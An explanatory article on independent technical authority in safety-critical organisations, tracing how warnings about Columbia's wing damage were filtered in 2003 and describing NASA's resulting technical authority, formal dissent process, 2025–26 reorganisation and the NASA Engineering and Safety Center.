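# Independent technical authority as a remedy for filtered safety information

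## Why do safety warnings get lost, and what is an independent technical authority?

An independent technical authority is an office inside an organisation that sets the technical requirements a project must meet and decides whether to allow exceptions to them. It answers to the top of the organisation, not to the managers who run the project. It is needed because managers tend to soften, delay or drop warnings as they pass them up, often with no wish to hide anything. The people who make the decisions then receive filtered safety information instead of the full warnings. NASA, the US space agency, adopted the idea from the US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Some AI developers now have posts that look similar, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's head of preparedness, but the people in them may not hold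 similar powers.

### Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, after 16 days in orbit, superheated air entered through the damaged edge and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board set out this physical cause in its *Report Volume I* (2003), but gave NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the foam.

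Image analysts noticed the strike on 17 January, the day after launch, while reviewing the launch films. No camera had a clear view of the impact. One site had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* reconstructs what followed almost hour by hour. The analysts had never seen a piece that large hit so late in the ascent, so their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy Space Center, to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which meant asking the Department of Defense. Hale knew the procedure and agreed to look into it.

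Engineers from NASA and its contractors meanwhile formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage, and soon found that to do this well they needed to know where the foam had hit. On 21 January two more requests went to managers at Johnson Space Center. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance who had staff on the team, phoned Lambert Austin, Johnson's head of shuttle systems integration. Austin then called a Defense Department office, stressing that he was only gathering information. The same afternoon the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

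Rocha's email took an unusual route. During a flight, such a request would normally go to the Mission Evaluation Room (the engineers supporting the flight), then to the Mission Management Team (the managers running it), and then to a flight controller who dealt with the military. But those managers had taken little part in the work of Rocha's team, and the engineers were more comfortable using their own chain of command. In the board's view, this route led programme managers to treat the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

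On 22 January a request for images did reach the military. Hale had called a Defense Department representative, who contacted US Strategic Command, where staff began looking for suitable sensors. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the request he and Hale had started. Ham then asked several people whether they had a "requirement" for pictures: the head of shuttle vehicle engineering, a senior contractor manager, the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room and a senior flight director. None did. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and has said publicly that she did not know its members wanted images. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request at 8:30 that morning, about ninety minutes after it was made. The next day another NASA liaison wrote to thank Strategic Command and asked for help in keeping future requests to "official channels".

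Managers did not want pictures, saying that turning the shuttle would interrupt experiments, that past images had been poor, and that nobody could do anything about damage anyway. But no one in the flight's chain of command had the clearance to know what the military's sensors could detect, and the board found no sign that anyone had asked.

The engineers heard of the refusal second-hand and took it as a final answer to their own request, though it was not quite that. A contractor manager told the team's other co-chair that only a "mandatory need" would reopen the matter. Rocha drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. When a colleague in mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own channel, he declined, thinking the programme's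 managers would have to agree anyway. She still raised it with a flight director, who checked and declared it "a dead issue". The team then dropped a slide about the images from its presentation.

On 24 January the team briefed the Mission Evaluation Room. An hour later the room's manager, Don McCormack, told the Mission Management Team the results without showing the charts. He reported possible "significant tile damage", no sign of a burn-through, and a lot of uncertainty about the debris. Ham restated this as "no issue for this mission", with only a possible repair after landing. The official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

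The board counted three requests for images and eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The first was an email Rocha sent on 19 January asking whether the crew would inspect the wing, which went unanswered. The last came on 29 January, when the Defense Department was still offering help and a senior NASA official accepted it only on a "not-to-interfere" basis, and no one ever took any pictures.

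The engineers' own analysis found no threat to the flight. Rocha reviewed and accepted the last part of it on 26 January, and the next day a group of engineers told their manager that they agreed, though most still wanted the images. So the managers had refused a request for more information, more than a warning. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Findings*, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis might have been possible if managers had established catastrophic damage before the flight's seventh day. Ham stopped the request on the seventh day, so only Page's request, made on the second, left time to act.

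### How the information got filtered

The most visible filter was summary. The team's briefing, already cut to fit the schedule, took 40 minutes, and McCormack's version took three. The board described information as getting "rolled-up" as it rises, and wrote that the uncertainties dropped out at this step. The transcript shows that McCormack did mention uncertainty, but he left out the reason to worry about it. The engineers had used a computer model called Crater, whose test data came from debris of about three cubic inches, to assess a piece they believed was 640 times larger (the board later put it at 400). Crater had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers used their judgement to set that result aside because the model usually overstated damage. A manager who hears only that there is "a lot of uncertainty" cannot tell whether this is a routine caveat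 or means that the model is being used hundreds of times outside its range.

The engineers' own slides had already obscured the point. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information, examined one for the board. Its title referred to "conservatism" in the test data, while the enormous difference in size appeared in the bottom line, under several levels of bullet points. Filtering can also happen without a manager. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, ran after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few selected engineers.

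A second filter was the burden of proof. Normally a project has to show that it is safe to proceed, but here the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would get the pictures they needed to show it. When investigators asked team members what a "mandatory need" was, most shrugged.

The same reversal had preceded the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold might damage the rubber seals. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and that the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The engineers said afterwards that they had lacked the data to convince NASA, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan points out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*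 that they did have it. After the accident, two investigators plotted seal damage against temperature for all past launches and found a clear link. Nobody had drawn that chart the night before the launch, when the engineers had a few hours to make their case, which shows that people given the burden of proof also need the time and staff to meet it.

Shuttle managers also "bought" safety services from NASA's field centres. The board wrote that under this arrangement programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". Congress's auditors had objected to it in 1990, but NASA had not changed it. At Johnson, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and ran a pre-launch review in which he was in effect assessing his own work. During Columbia's flight, safety representatives attended the meetings at every level,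 but they listened and concurred, and the debris strike appears only twice in their console log.

Money was only part of the reason for this silence. On 22 January a headquarters safety manager, Mike Card, raised the question of images with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official. O'Connor worked at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme, but still deferred to its managers. His job allowed for this, since the board found that his office was responsible for safety policy and advice, not for carrying out safety work on the shuttle.

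### Structural secrecy

Vaughan calls the underlying condition structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure and its relations with regulators keep people from knowing what goes on inside it. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. Work splits into specialities with their own languages, distance and rank separate the people who know from the people who decide, and executive summaries leave things out. Rules meant to spread information can make this worse by producing paperwork that nobody reads. NASA had safety panels and a demanding pre-launch review in which outsiders challenged each group's risk assessment. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers relied on the engineers closest to each one for the underlying analysis, so they "could only challenge what was presented to them". Vaughan had expected to find misconduct behind the Challenger launch,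 but she found that the managers accused of hiding problems had followed the rules.

If Vaughan is right, honest managers and better reviews will not solve the problem, because the reviewers still depend on the people they review. The board that investigated the Columbia accident reached much the same view, but its view was not fully independent of hers. She joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006).

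### What an independent technical authority is

Before the accident, the shuttle programme's managers controlled schedule, cost, safety and the technical requirements. They could also grant waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed although a requirement is not met. The board recommended that programme management keep control of cost and schedule, while a separate body of engineers took over the requirements and waivers, with a voice "equal to yet independent of" the programme managers. "Technical authority" means both this power over requirements and waivers and the person who holds it.

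A project can go ahead if its manager ignores an adviser's objection, but not if an independent technical authority declines to sign a waiver. The manager then has to make a case for going ahead. For decades, NASA had advice from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel reviewed NASA's plans and made recommendations, but it could not refuse anything.

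An auditor checks whether people followed the requirements, often after the fact, but does not write the requirements or decide on exceptions to them. Auditing is therefore a poor safeguard when a project's requirements have been quietly loosened but its paperwork is in order.

An outside regulator can have more power than any internal office because its orders have legal force. But its staff work in a different place for a different employer, so Vaughan's point about reviewers who see only what others present to them applies even more to them. A technical authority has engineers inside the organisation, close enough to the work to notice problems that nobody has presented.

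A whistleblower channel can pass on a warning but has no power to decide what to do about it, and it works only if someone is willing to use it. NASA had an anonymous reporting system and posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". Rocha quoted the poster in an email he never sent. It is also unclear what he could have reported, since he had no violation to expose and only thought that somebody should take a photograph.

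### Six features to judge such an office by

Most of the scorecard below follows from the board's diagnosis, although the board did not draw one up. Each feature guards against a different kind of filtering.

- A reporting line to the top that does not pass through programme management. This is the guard against softening and delay by the managers in between. It does little alone. After Challenger, a presidential commission asked for a safety chief who would report directly to NASA's head and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left out the authority, and 17 years later O'Connor deferred.

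- Separate funding. People who live off a project's budget have a reason to hold their tongues, and a manager who buys safety work by the yard can buy less of it. Money from elsewhere removes both pressures.

- Ownership of requirements and waivers. Without it, a project can redefine a danger until there is no warning left to pass on. The shuttle's original design did not allow for foam debris, yet foam came off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable images, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance matter. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002 they did not even class it as an anomaly, and they let the deadline for dealing with it slip until after Columbia's flight. During that flight Ham herself called the reasoning for flying on "lousy". The wider record was no better. Of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, 3,233 had waivers,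 and nobody had reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

- Power to stop work. A warning can arrive intact and managers can still set it aside. If the project needs the authority's consent, the burden of proof returns to the people who want to proceed. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of "three keys" to every launch, and the board, while calling the scheme imperfect, agreed that such an office should be able to halt preparations or step in after launch. How much a veto of this kind is worth depends on who can overrule it, and whether they have to do so in writing.

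- Its own access to data and its own staff. This is the direct answer to structural secrecy. NASA's safety staff could not do detailed analysis themselves, so they either endorsed the programme's work or argued in meetings against people who knew more. Nobody at NASA had tested what a large piece of foam would do to the wing's front edge. The investigators did, after the accident, and one impact left a hole of 16 by 17 inches. For Columbia this feature probably mattered more than a power to stop, because the shuttle was already in orbit. What the engineers lacked was someone outside the programme who could order a photograph.

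- Protection of the holder's post. Fear filters information before anyone has written it down: members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that they expected ridicule from peers and managers if they spoke up. A fixed term, or a rule that only the top of the organisation can remove the holder, makes an unwelcome refusal less costly to the person who gives it. The board's evidence is thinnest here. It noted that the director of Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, serves at least eight years, but it listed this as a way of retaining knowledge and drew no lesson from it about independence. The case for protection rests on a plainer consideration, which is that a manager who can replace the authority does not need to win the argument.

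## How does NASA's technical authority work?

At NASA, a project that cannot meet a technical requirement must get permission from someone outside the project. That person may be an engineer, a safety officer or a medical officer, and may refuse. The NASA Administrator delegates this authority to them and can overrule a refusal. NASA created this system in response to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had asked for a more independent one.

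### What the Columbia board asked for

The main proposal is R7.5-1 in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations*. The board wanted an "independent Technical Engineering Authority" to take charge of the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. At a minimum, this body would:

- develop and maintain technical standards for every part of the shuttle programme
- be the only body able to grant waivers to those standards
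- analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for analysing how parts fail and for reporting hazards
- analyse the hazards that arise when parts act on one another
- decide what is and is not an anomaly
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch
- approve the terms of the recertification that the shuttle would need to fly beyond 2010.

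NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

Waivers are only one item on this list. Under R7.5-1, for instance, the shuttle's managers could not have declined to classify the foam strike of October 2002 as an anomaly. The item on interactions between parts is also relevant to the Columbia accident, because foam from the tank damaged the wing.

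The board made two further recommendations about existing offices. R7.5-2 called for giving NASA's headquarters safety office, which until then had only set policy and given advice, its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's entire safety organisation. R7.5-3 called for reorganising the Space Shuttle Integration Office, which was inside the programme, so that it could integrate all the shuttle's elements, including the orbiter.

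Under R9.1-1, NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the three changes before the next launch, then report to Congress every year on its progress. The board did not require NASA to finish any of the changes before flying again.

### Warrants, and why NASA gave them up

NASA's first version followed the board's wording fairly closely. The agency made its Chief Engineer, a headquarters official, the technical authority, and the Chief Engineer issued warrants to named engineers. A warrant gave its holder authority over the requirements for one system, such as the shuttle's main engines, or for one discipline, such as materials. The holders worked at NASA's field centres but answered to the Chief Engineer for what they decided under the warrant.

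The warrant holders had the power to decide, but the heads of the centres' existing engineering departments had the engineers and laboratories, so the warrant holders needed to borrow staff to do the job well. A project could get two engineering answers from one centre. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in 2005, replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the centre directors and their ordinary engineering management. NASA wrote this system into its rules for space flight projects as NPR 7120.5D, and its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the system as an implementation of R7.5-1.

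This change gave the people making the decisions the support of a department, which matters a good deal if structural secrecy is the problem. But the authority no longer went directly from headquarters to an engineer who, for that purpose, was loyal only to the Chief Engineer. It now went through a centre director, who has other concerns.

### Three lines of authority

NASA (2020) set out the present rules in its *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook*, last revised in December 2023. The handbook has an expiry date of January 2025, but NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer Functions* still lists it as a source for how technical authority works.

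Technical authority now has three lines. Engineering covers whether designs meet their technical standards; safety and mission assurance covers hazards, reliability and quality; health and medical covers what a flight does to the people on it. All three start with the Administrator. The engineering and safety lines pass to the Associate Administrator, who acts as the agency's chief operating officer, then to the Chief Engineer and the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance, and from them to the centre directors, who hand the authority on to selected people at their centres. In the handbook, the health and medical line goes from the Administrator to the Chief Health and Medical Officer and then to people at the centres. (The Chief Engineer's office describes all three lines as passing through the Associate Administrator, so NASA's own documents do not quite agree.)

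A centre engineer who refuses a waiver is using power delegated by the Administrator, and anyone in the chain of delegation between them can reclaim the decision.

NASA pays the people who hold delegated technical authority from funds that programme management does not control. This rule covers only the technical authorities, so engineers who do the detailed work for a project may still depend on the project's budget.

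According to the handbook, a technical authority has four basic functions:

- giving an independent view of the project's work and its technical risks
- making sure that the direction a project receives reflects the view of the centre or, where appropriate, of NASA's technical authorities as a group
- deciding on requests for waivers from the "technical baseline", the set of requirements that the technical authorities own
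- running the formal dissent process where a dispute concerns that baseline.

The project manager still remains "ultimately responsible" for the project's safety. One reason for this is that two people who share a responsibility can each assume that the other has dealt with it. A manager who could hand safety to the technical authority would also be free to think only about the launch date. However, a manager who answers for safety can sincerely believe that he should have the final say on it.

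NASA also now treats "tailoring", the adjustment of requirements to fit a particular project, as normal. Projects should do most of it early, so that they need fewer waivers later. In the same handbook, NASA describes a cultural shift towards "Risk Leadership", meant to increase "decision velocity", and tells projects to cut requirements to the minimum needed for safety and success. The technical authorities have to concur with these cuts, which is a real safeguard. But an outsider can learn little from a short list of waivers, since the project may have met its requirements or negotiated the difficult ones away at the start.

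### A valve that misses its standard

In an invented example that follows NASA's actual rules, a project is building a capsule for astronauts. An engineering standard requires one valve in the propulsion system to hold its seal through 500 openings, but in tests it starts to leak after 380. The planned flight needs about 60. A new valve would take five months, so the project manager asks for a waiver.

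The organisation that imposed a requirement also decides on exceptions to it, unless it has formally delegated that decision. If a valve standard belongs to the centre, for example, the engineer who holds the centre director's delegated authority decides. If the standard came from the Chief Engineer's office, the decision may have to go to headquarters. In *Delegation Guidance for Office of Chief Engineer (OCE) Requirements*, Pellicciotti, then Chief Engineer, kept some of these decisions for himself and required the relevant technical authorities to review every exception to his office's requirements. The rule covers only requirements that a higher level has imposed on a lower one, so it does not apply to a target that the project set for itself.

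The project manager points out that 380 openings is more than six times what the flight needs. The technical authority asks why the seal fails, learns that nobody knows, and notices that the project has tested three valves. She refuses the waiver because she does not trust a margin calculated from three examples of an unexplained failure.

The manager cannot now fly the valve on his own decision. He can replace it, or he can test more valves, find the cause and ask again, which is probably what the technical authority hopes for. He can also appeal the refusal, but he may not need to, since management at the next level up must hear about the request promptly and can confirm or overrule the decision.

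If he does appeal, he uses the same formal dissent procedure that an engineer would use against a manager. He and the technical authority first write down together the facts they agree on, then their separate positions, with reasons and recommendations. They present these jointly to the next level on both sides. NASA does not prescribe a fixed ladder for every case, but its reporting lines since May 2026 give roughly this one:

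| Stage | Programme side | Engineering side |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision | Project manager | Technical authority for the project |
| First appeal | Programme manager | Centre director, or a senior engineer with the director's delegated authority |
| Second appeal | Head of the mission directorate | Chief Engineer |
| Final appeal | Administrator | Administrator |

(A mission directorate is one of the headquarters divisions that run NASA's programmes, such as human spaceflight. Until May 2026 the Associate Administrator was a separate stage before the Administrator.)

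If the programme manager and the centre director both side with the project, the engineer who refused the waiver can take her own formal dissent to the next level.

If every engineer in the chain instead opposes flying the valve, the head of the mission directorate can take the case to the Administrator, who can still let the project fly it. The technical authority can therefore veto the project manager's decision, but her centre director, the Chief Engineer, the Associate Administrator and the Administrator can each overrule that veto. Anyone who overrules a lower authority has to explain the decision to the person who raised the issue and to those above that person in the chain. The dissent goes on record, but NASA does not specify that the explanation be in writing.

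NASA requires three kinds of formal consent to a risk to human safety. The relevant technical authorities must concur, on the technical merits, that the risk is acceptable. The people who will take the risk must agree to assume it. The responsible manager must then accept it. If a leaking propulsion valve could kill someone, the decision would involve the safety technical authority and, if the propellant is toxic, probably the medical one as well. Either could object even after the engineers had accepted the risk.

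The crew's consent is the most unusual of the three, since the crew could not do the analysis themselves and would have to rely on someone they trust to judge it. An official spokesperson can consent on the astronauts' behalf, together with their chain of supervisors. In 2018, NASA was still working out what part the director of Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based, should play in accepting risks to the crew. An Administrator's authority to overrule a crew is also less clear than the authority to overrule engineers, because the engineers exercise a power that was originally the Administrator's, whereas an astronaut's agreement to get into the capsule was never the Administrator's to give.

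### Formal dissent when there is no waiver to refuse

The valve is an easy case in one respect, because a standard existed. Most disagreements are about a judgement, a plan, or a test that somebody wants to skip. Under NASA's rules, any team member who disagrees with such a decision can come to agree with it, support it despite disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent.

NASA reserves formal dissent for decisions that the dissenter believes work against the agency's interests and matter enough for senior managers to review soon. The dissenter has to ask specifically for NASA to record the objection and resolve it through the formal process. The parties then follow the same steps as the project manager and the engineer did over the valve. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or with how managers handled the case can appeal level by level, up to the Administrator. A centre director can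 ask for a faster hearing at any level if the matter is urgent.

Formal dissent addresses one of the failures in the Columbia case by giving engineers a permitted way to go up the chain of command. Rocha would have had a way to raise what he wrote in his unsent email about the wing images.

The procedure looks weaker in how it assigns the burden of proof. A project that wants a waiver has to make the case for it, and the technical authority doesn't have to prove the project wrong. When a decision breaks no requirement, however, anyone who dissents has to make the case against it, with a "clear and sound rationale". This rule is reasonable, since otherwise anyone could stall any decision by being stubborn. But an engineer who worries that nobody has enough data will find it hard to supply a sound rationale without the data. The Columbia engineers would have had to argue that their uncertainty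 was itself a good enough reason to take a photograph. They would have been right, but managers find that kind of argument easy to dismiss.

In its policy, NASA promises "no suppression or retribution" against people with divergent views, but nothing in the procedure gives a dissenter a protected post.

### How far this is from what the board wanted

NASA applied technical authority more widely than the board recommended. R7.5-1 was about the shuttle, which last flew in 2011, but technical authority now applies across the agency's programmes and includes a medical line that the board had not asked for. The funding is also close to what the board recommended.

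The power over waivers is weaker. The board wanted a "sole waiver-granting authority". At NASA, both the technical authority and programme management must approve an exception before it takes effect, and higher management can reverse the technical authority's decision. Requiring a manager's approval is harmless, since a manager normally wants the waiver, but the possibility of reversal matters. Any organisation with one head needs someone who can settle disputes, so the Administrator could presumably have overruled the board's proposed authority too. But the board did not propose a series of people below the Administrator who could also overrule it.

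NASA's system departs most from the board's recommendation on cost and schedule. The board wanted the technical authority to have no connection to either, but the engineering and safety lines of authority run through the centre directors, who have many. The directors are accountable for all the work assigned to their centres, allocate people and facilities to it, and, according to NASA, have "a strong and vested interest" in the mission. They normally make no decisions about a project's cost and schedule, but a mission directorate can delegate that power to them. A director who has spent years winning a project for the centre is therefore one of the people who can overrule an engineer who refuses to grant it a waiver.

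The argument for accepting this arrangement is that the engineers work for the center directors, which is also why NASA abandoned the warrants. An authority separate from everyone with an interest in the mission might also lack anyone who understands the hardware.

Some of the other duties the board proposed for the technical authority seem to be missing from the present arrangement. The board wanted the authority to verify launch readiness independently. At NASA, the heads of the mission directorates approve launch readiness, and the technical authorities take part through their say over risks. The board also wanted the authority to decide what counts as an anomaly, which is not one of the four basic functions NASA gives its technical authorities. That gap may still matter. In its latest annual report, which NASA released in February 2026, the agency's outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel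 recommended that NASA require timely declaration of a "mishap or high-visibility close call".

NASA has followed recommendation R7.5-2 to about the same extent. The board wanted headquarters to command the shuttle's safety staff directly. NASA's safety authority starts at headquarters but reaches projects through the centre directors, as engineering authority does.

### The review of 2017–18

NASA put the same question to itself in February 2017, when it set a team to find out whether the agency was meeting the intent of the board's report. Two of its senior councils met together in April 2018 to decide what to do with the results, which NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) sets out. ("BSA" stands for Business Services Assessment.)

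The team had originally recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. After comments from inside the agency, the councils kept the existing structure, scope and independent funding. A plan to standardise the technical authorities' roles across the agency became a plan to clarify them. To pass the lessons of Challenger and Columbia on to younger staff, the councils also asked for more personal contact with people who remembered the accidents and more use of NASA's annual Day of Remembrance.

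The decision memo records choices and does not judge whether NASA was meeting the board's intent. The councils told the chief financial officer to identify the "common and minimum core" of independently funded posts and to look for gaps as well as "potential overages". Where NASA's documents and its practice disagreed about who paid for what, staff were to correct the documents. Separate funding keeps the money out of a project manager's control, but it does not guarantee that there will be enough. By September the agency had identified a risk that its health and medical line was short of money. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) gave the Chief Engineer until February 2019 to produce a plan for addressing that risk.

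The review also found confusion over dissent. Staff at the time distinguished a "dissenting opinion" from a "Dissenting Opinion", and only the capitalized one triggered the formal process. The team wanted guidelines on when an informal dissent should become a formal one. The councils chose to explain to the workforce how to escalate a dissent, and to speed up escalation where appropriate.

A second team, from the headquarters offices of all three technical authorities, presented its proposals in February 2020. NASA (2020) told its centre directors in a June memo that the agency's leaders had immediately accepted one of them, to rename the procedure "Formal Dissent". The agency added the new name to its handbook and updated the process in August. This was a modest reform, but perhaps not a trivial one, because the old name was hard to tell from the ordinary phrase in speech, where its capital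 letters were lost.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

NASA cut more than 4,000 civil servant positions in 2025, according to the website Legis1's report on a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In its report on that year, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, along with the workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys its spacecraft. The panel expected staff numbers to fall to their lowest since 1960 and warned that NASA was losing the technical oversight it needed to manage its Moon missions and the last years of the space station, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Commercial contracts make oversight harder because the company owns the design and NASA's engineers see less of it. The panel also wanted a strong, independent technical authority as commercial contracting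 expands, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

The White House wanted to go further and cut NASA's budget by about a quarter. In its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), it asked Congress to reduce the agency's total from $24.8 billion in 2025 to $18.8 billion in 2026. By May 2026 the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, was telling staff that they had the resources for their work.

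The cuts matter because the authority depends on people who can do their own analysis. In December 2023, NASA added a section on "Technical Excellence" to the handbook, stating that the technical authorities are only as effective as the skills and resources of the people doing the job. An engineer who can refuse the valve but has nobody to test it is in a position close to that of the safety staff before Columbia.

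NASA (2026) then announced a bigger change to the structure, with new reporting lines, on 22 May 2026. The mission directorates, which had reported to the Associate Administrator, now report directly to the Administrator. The centre directors still report to the Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who has also become Chief Engineer. The two posts had been separate, and the previous Chief Engineer, Joe Pellicciotti, is retiring.

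Isaacman (2026), in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, defended this as closer to the Columbia board's conclusions, and he has a point. Under the old reporting lines, the Associate Administrator supervised both the mission directorates and the Chief Engineer, so an appeal over a waiver reached someone responsible for the programme's progress. Now the most senior engineer runs no programmes, which Isaacman expects will make him more objective. The engineer also outranks the people he may have to refuse, which no earlier Chief Engineer did.

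The changes also have drawbacks. The Administrator, who makes the final decision on any appeal, now directly supervises the mission directorates and so is closer to one side of the argument than before. An appeal also has one fewer stage, which makes it quicker but removes a person who might have changed the outcome. If the delegations in the handbook still stand, the safety line now passes through the Chief Engineer, so two lines that the rules keep separate depend on the same person. The Chief Engineer also has a large second job. Isaacman wants him to empower the technical authorities "with a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience", an odd instruction for someone who may be most useful when he delays work.

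The rest of the Chief Engineer's office has also changed. *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer* (Dodson, 2026) announced that Koch, who flew around the Moon on Artemis II earlier that year, would take up the post on 1 November after a retirement. Adam Steltzner of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory became a separate chief engineer for special projects, including a planned Moon base and a nuclear-powered spacecraft.

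Two of Isaacman's other orders could affect independence. The first would fund the centres' most important capabilities whether or not a current mission needs them. This should leave engineers less dependent on projects, though he also wants funding to tie the centres more closely to the mission directorates they support. The second would put engineering, safety, operations and procurement staff into one integrated team for the Moon base to speed up decisions. Safety staff on the team will see more of the work, but whether they can still refuse part of it depends on who they report to, which the order does not specify.

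Isaacman also gave the Associate Administrator 60 days to recommend how to "better align, integrate, and empower" the technical authorities while preserving the independence of each. The recommendations were to cover a possible fourth authority, an Operations Technical Authority, to represent the people who fly and control missions. They were due in July 2026, but NASA does not appear to have published them.

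## What does the NASA Engineering and Safety Center do?

The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) investigates technical problems in NASA's projects, using people and money that the projects do not control. A technical authority who has to rule on a leaking valve can ask the NESC to find out why it leaks, but the NESC does not make the ruling. It cannot grant or refuse a waiver, and under NASA's current rules it has no power to stop a launch.

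### Why NASA set it up

Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, announced the NESC in July 2003, a month before the Columbia board published its report. According to SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*, O'Keefe promised it would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission".

NASA created the NESC because safety staff needed expertise and resources for independent reviews, according to the centre's management plan (NASA, 2003). Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief who had deferred to the shuttle's managers over the images of Columbia's wing, signed the plan. His office would fund the NESC and be one of its main customers, so he now had engineers to send when he doubted a programme's answer.

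Technical authority was a separate, slower reform. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) reported that NASA's chiefs of engineering and safety were still working out its details in May 2004, when Ralph Roe, the NESC's first director, presented the center's first four assessments. This was perhaps because Roe could begin by borrowing engineers, while the technical authorities had to take over decisions that managers were used to making.

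### Where it sits and how big it is

The NESC has its head office at Langley Research Center in Virginia and representatives at NASA's other field centres. At first its director took direction from the Chief Engineer, the head of Langley and O'Connor. NASA later moved the NESC's funding to the Chief Engineer's office, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the NESC*. Under the directive on the agency's organisation (NASA, 2015), the NESC's director reports to the Chief Engineer. NASA kept this arrangement when it amended the directive in January 2024.

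If the NESC director still reports to NASA's Chief Engineer, that has meant reporting to Amit Kshatriya since May 2026. Kshatriya does not supervise the mission directorates, so the NESC would remain outside the management of the missions it examines.

In 2004 the NESC had about 60 full-time staff, up to 200 part-time helpers and a budget of $45 million, which Roe thought might be too small. For its twentieth anniversary, NASA (2023) reported about 1,100 experts on call, over 1,200 completed assessments and more than 160 requests in progress. Tim Wilson, the director, spent much of his day dividing a fixed budget among those requests. These numbers predate NASA's 2025 staff cuts, so the NESC may have fewer experts now.

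### From a request to a report

Under NASA's 2003 plan, almost anyone in the agency could ask the NESC for an assessment, including programmes, senior managers, safety staff and engineers at the field centres. The NESC's own staff could propose one based on something they heard in a programme's meetings or a pattern they noticed in its past failures. An engineer acting alone could submit a request through a website, anonymously if necessary. At least two of the first 49 requests were anonymous.

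The NESC helps people who lack the data for a formal dissent. They can bring it a concern worth investigating, and the NESC does the investigation. Had it existed during Columbia's final flight, Rodney Rocha could have taken his worry about the wing to the NESC's engineer at Johnson Space Center. That engineer would have sat on the programme's review boards without a vote, but with the right to request action from them. It is unclear whether the NESC could have obtained a photograph within a few days.

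Requests go to the NESC Review Board, which the director chairs. The board has about 35 members and met weekly when NASA described it in its FAQ. It considers a request's technical merit, then ranks it by how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. By 2023 Wilson was giving top priority to projects in their flight phase and postponing less urgent work until the next financial year.

In January 2022, materials engineers in the Commercial Crew Program, which buys astronaut flights from companies, asked the center to help judge corrosion on a heat shield that was due to fly again on a Dragon capsule. The request form, NASA's *Corrosion Evaluation of Dragon Heat Shield for Reuse* (2022), lists the highest priority and a named lead, and classes the job as "technical support" rather than a "technical assessment". The distinction mattered in the 2003 plan because engineers who help a programme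 solve a problem cannot then review the solution independently.

The NESC begins a full assessment by choosing a leader. If the problem falls within one discipline, such as materials or software, the leader is normally that discipline's senior expert. Problems that span several disciplines go to a principal engineer, who is a full-time NESC employee. The leader then recruits from standing groups of specialists across the country. In 2023, 73 percent of these specialists worked for NASA, 21 percent worked for industry, and the rest came from universities, other government bodies and consultancies.

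The NESC pays the field centres for work they do on its behalf, and the borrowed engineers later return to their usual jobs. Borrowing engineers is a sensible answer to structural secrecy, since a team can include people who know similar hardware well but do not work on the project. However, an engineer who criticises a project may be back in a department that works for it within a few months.

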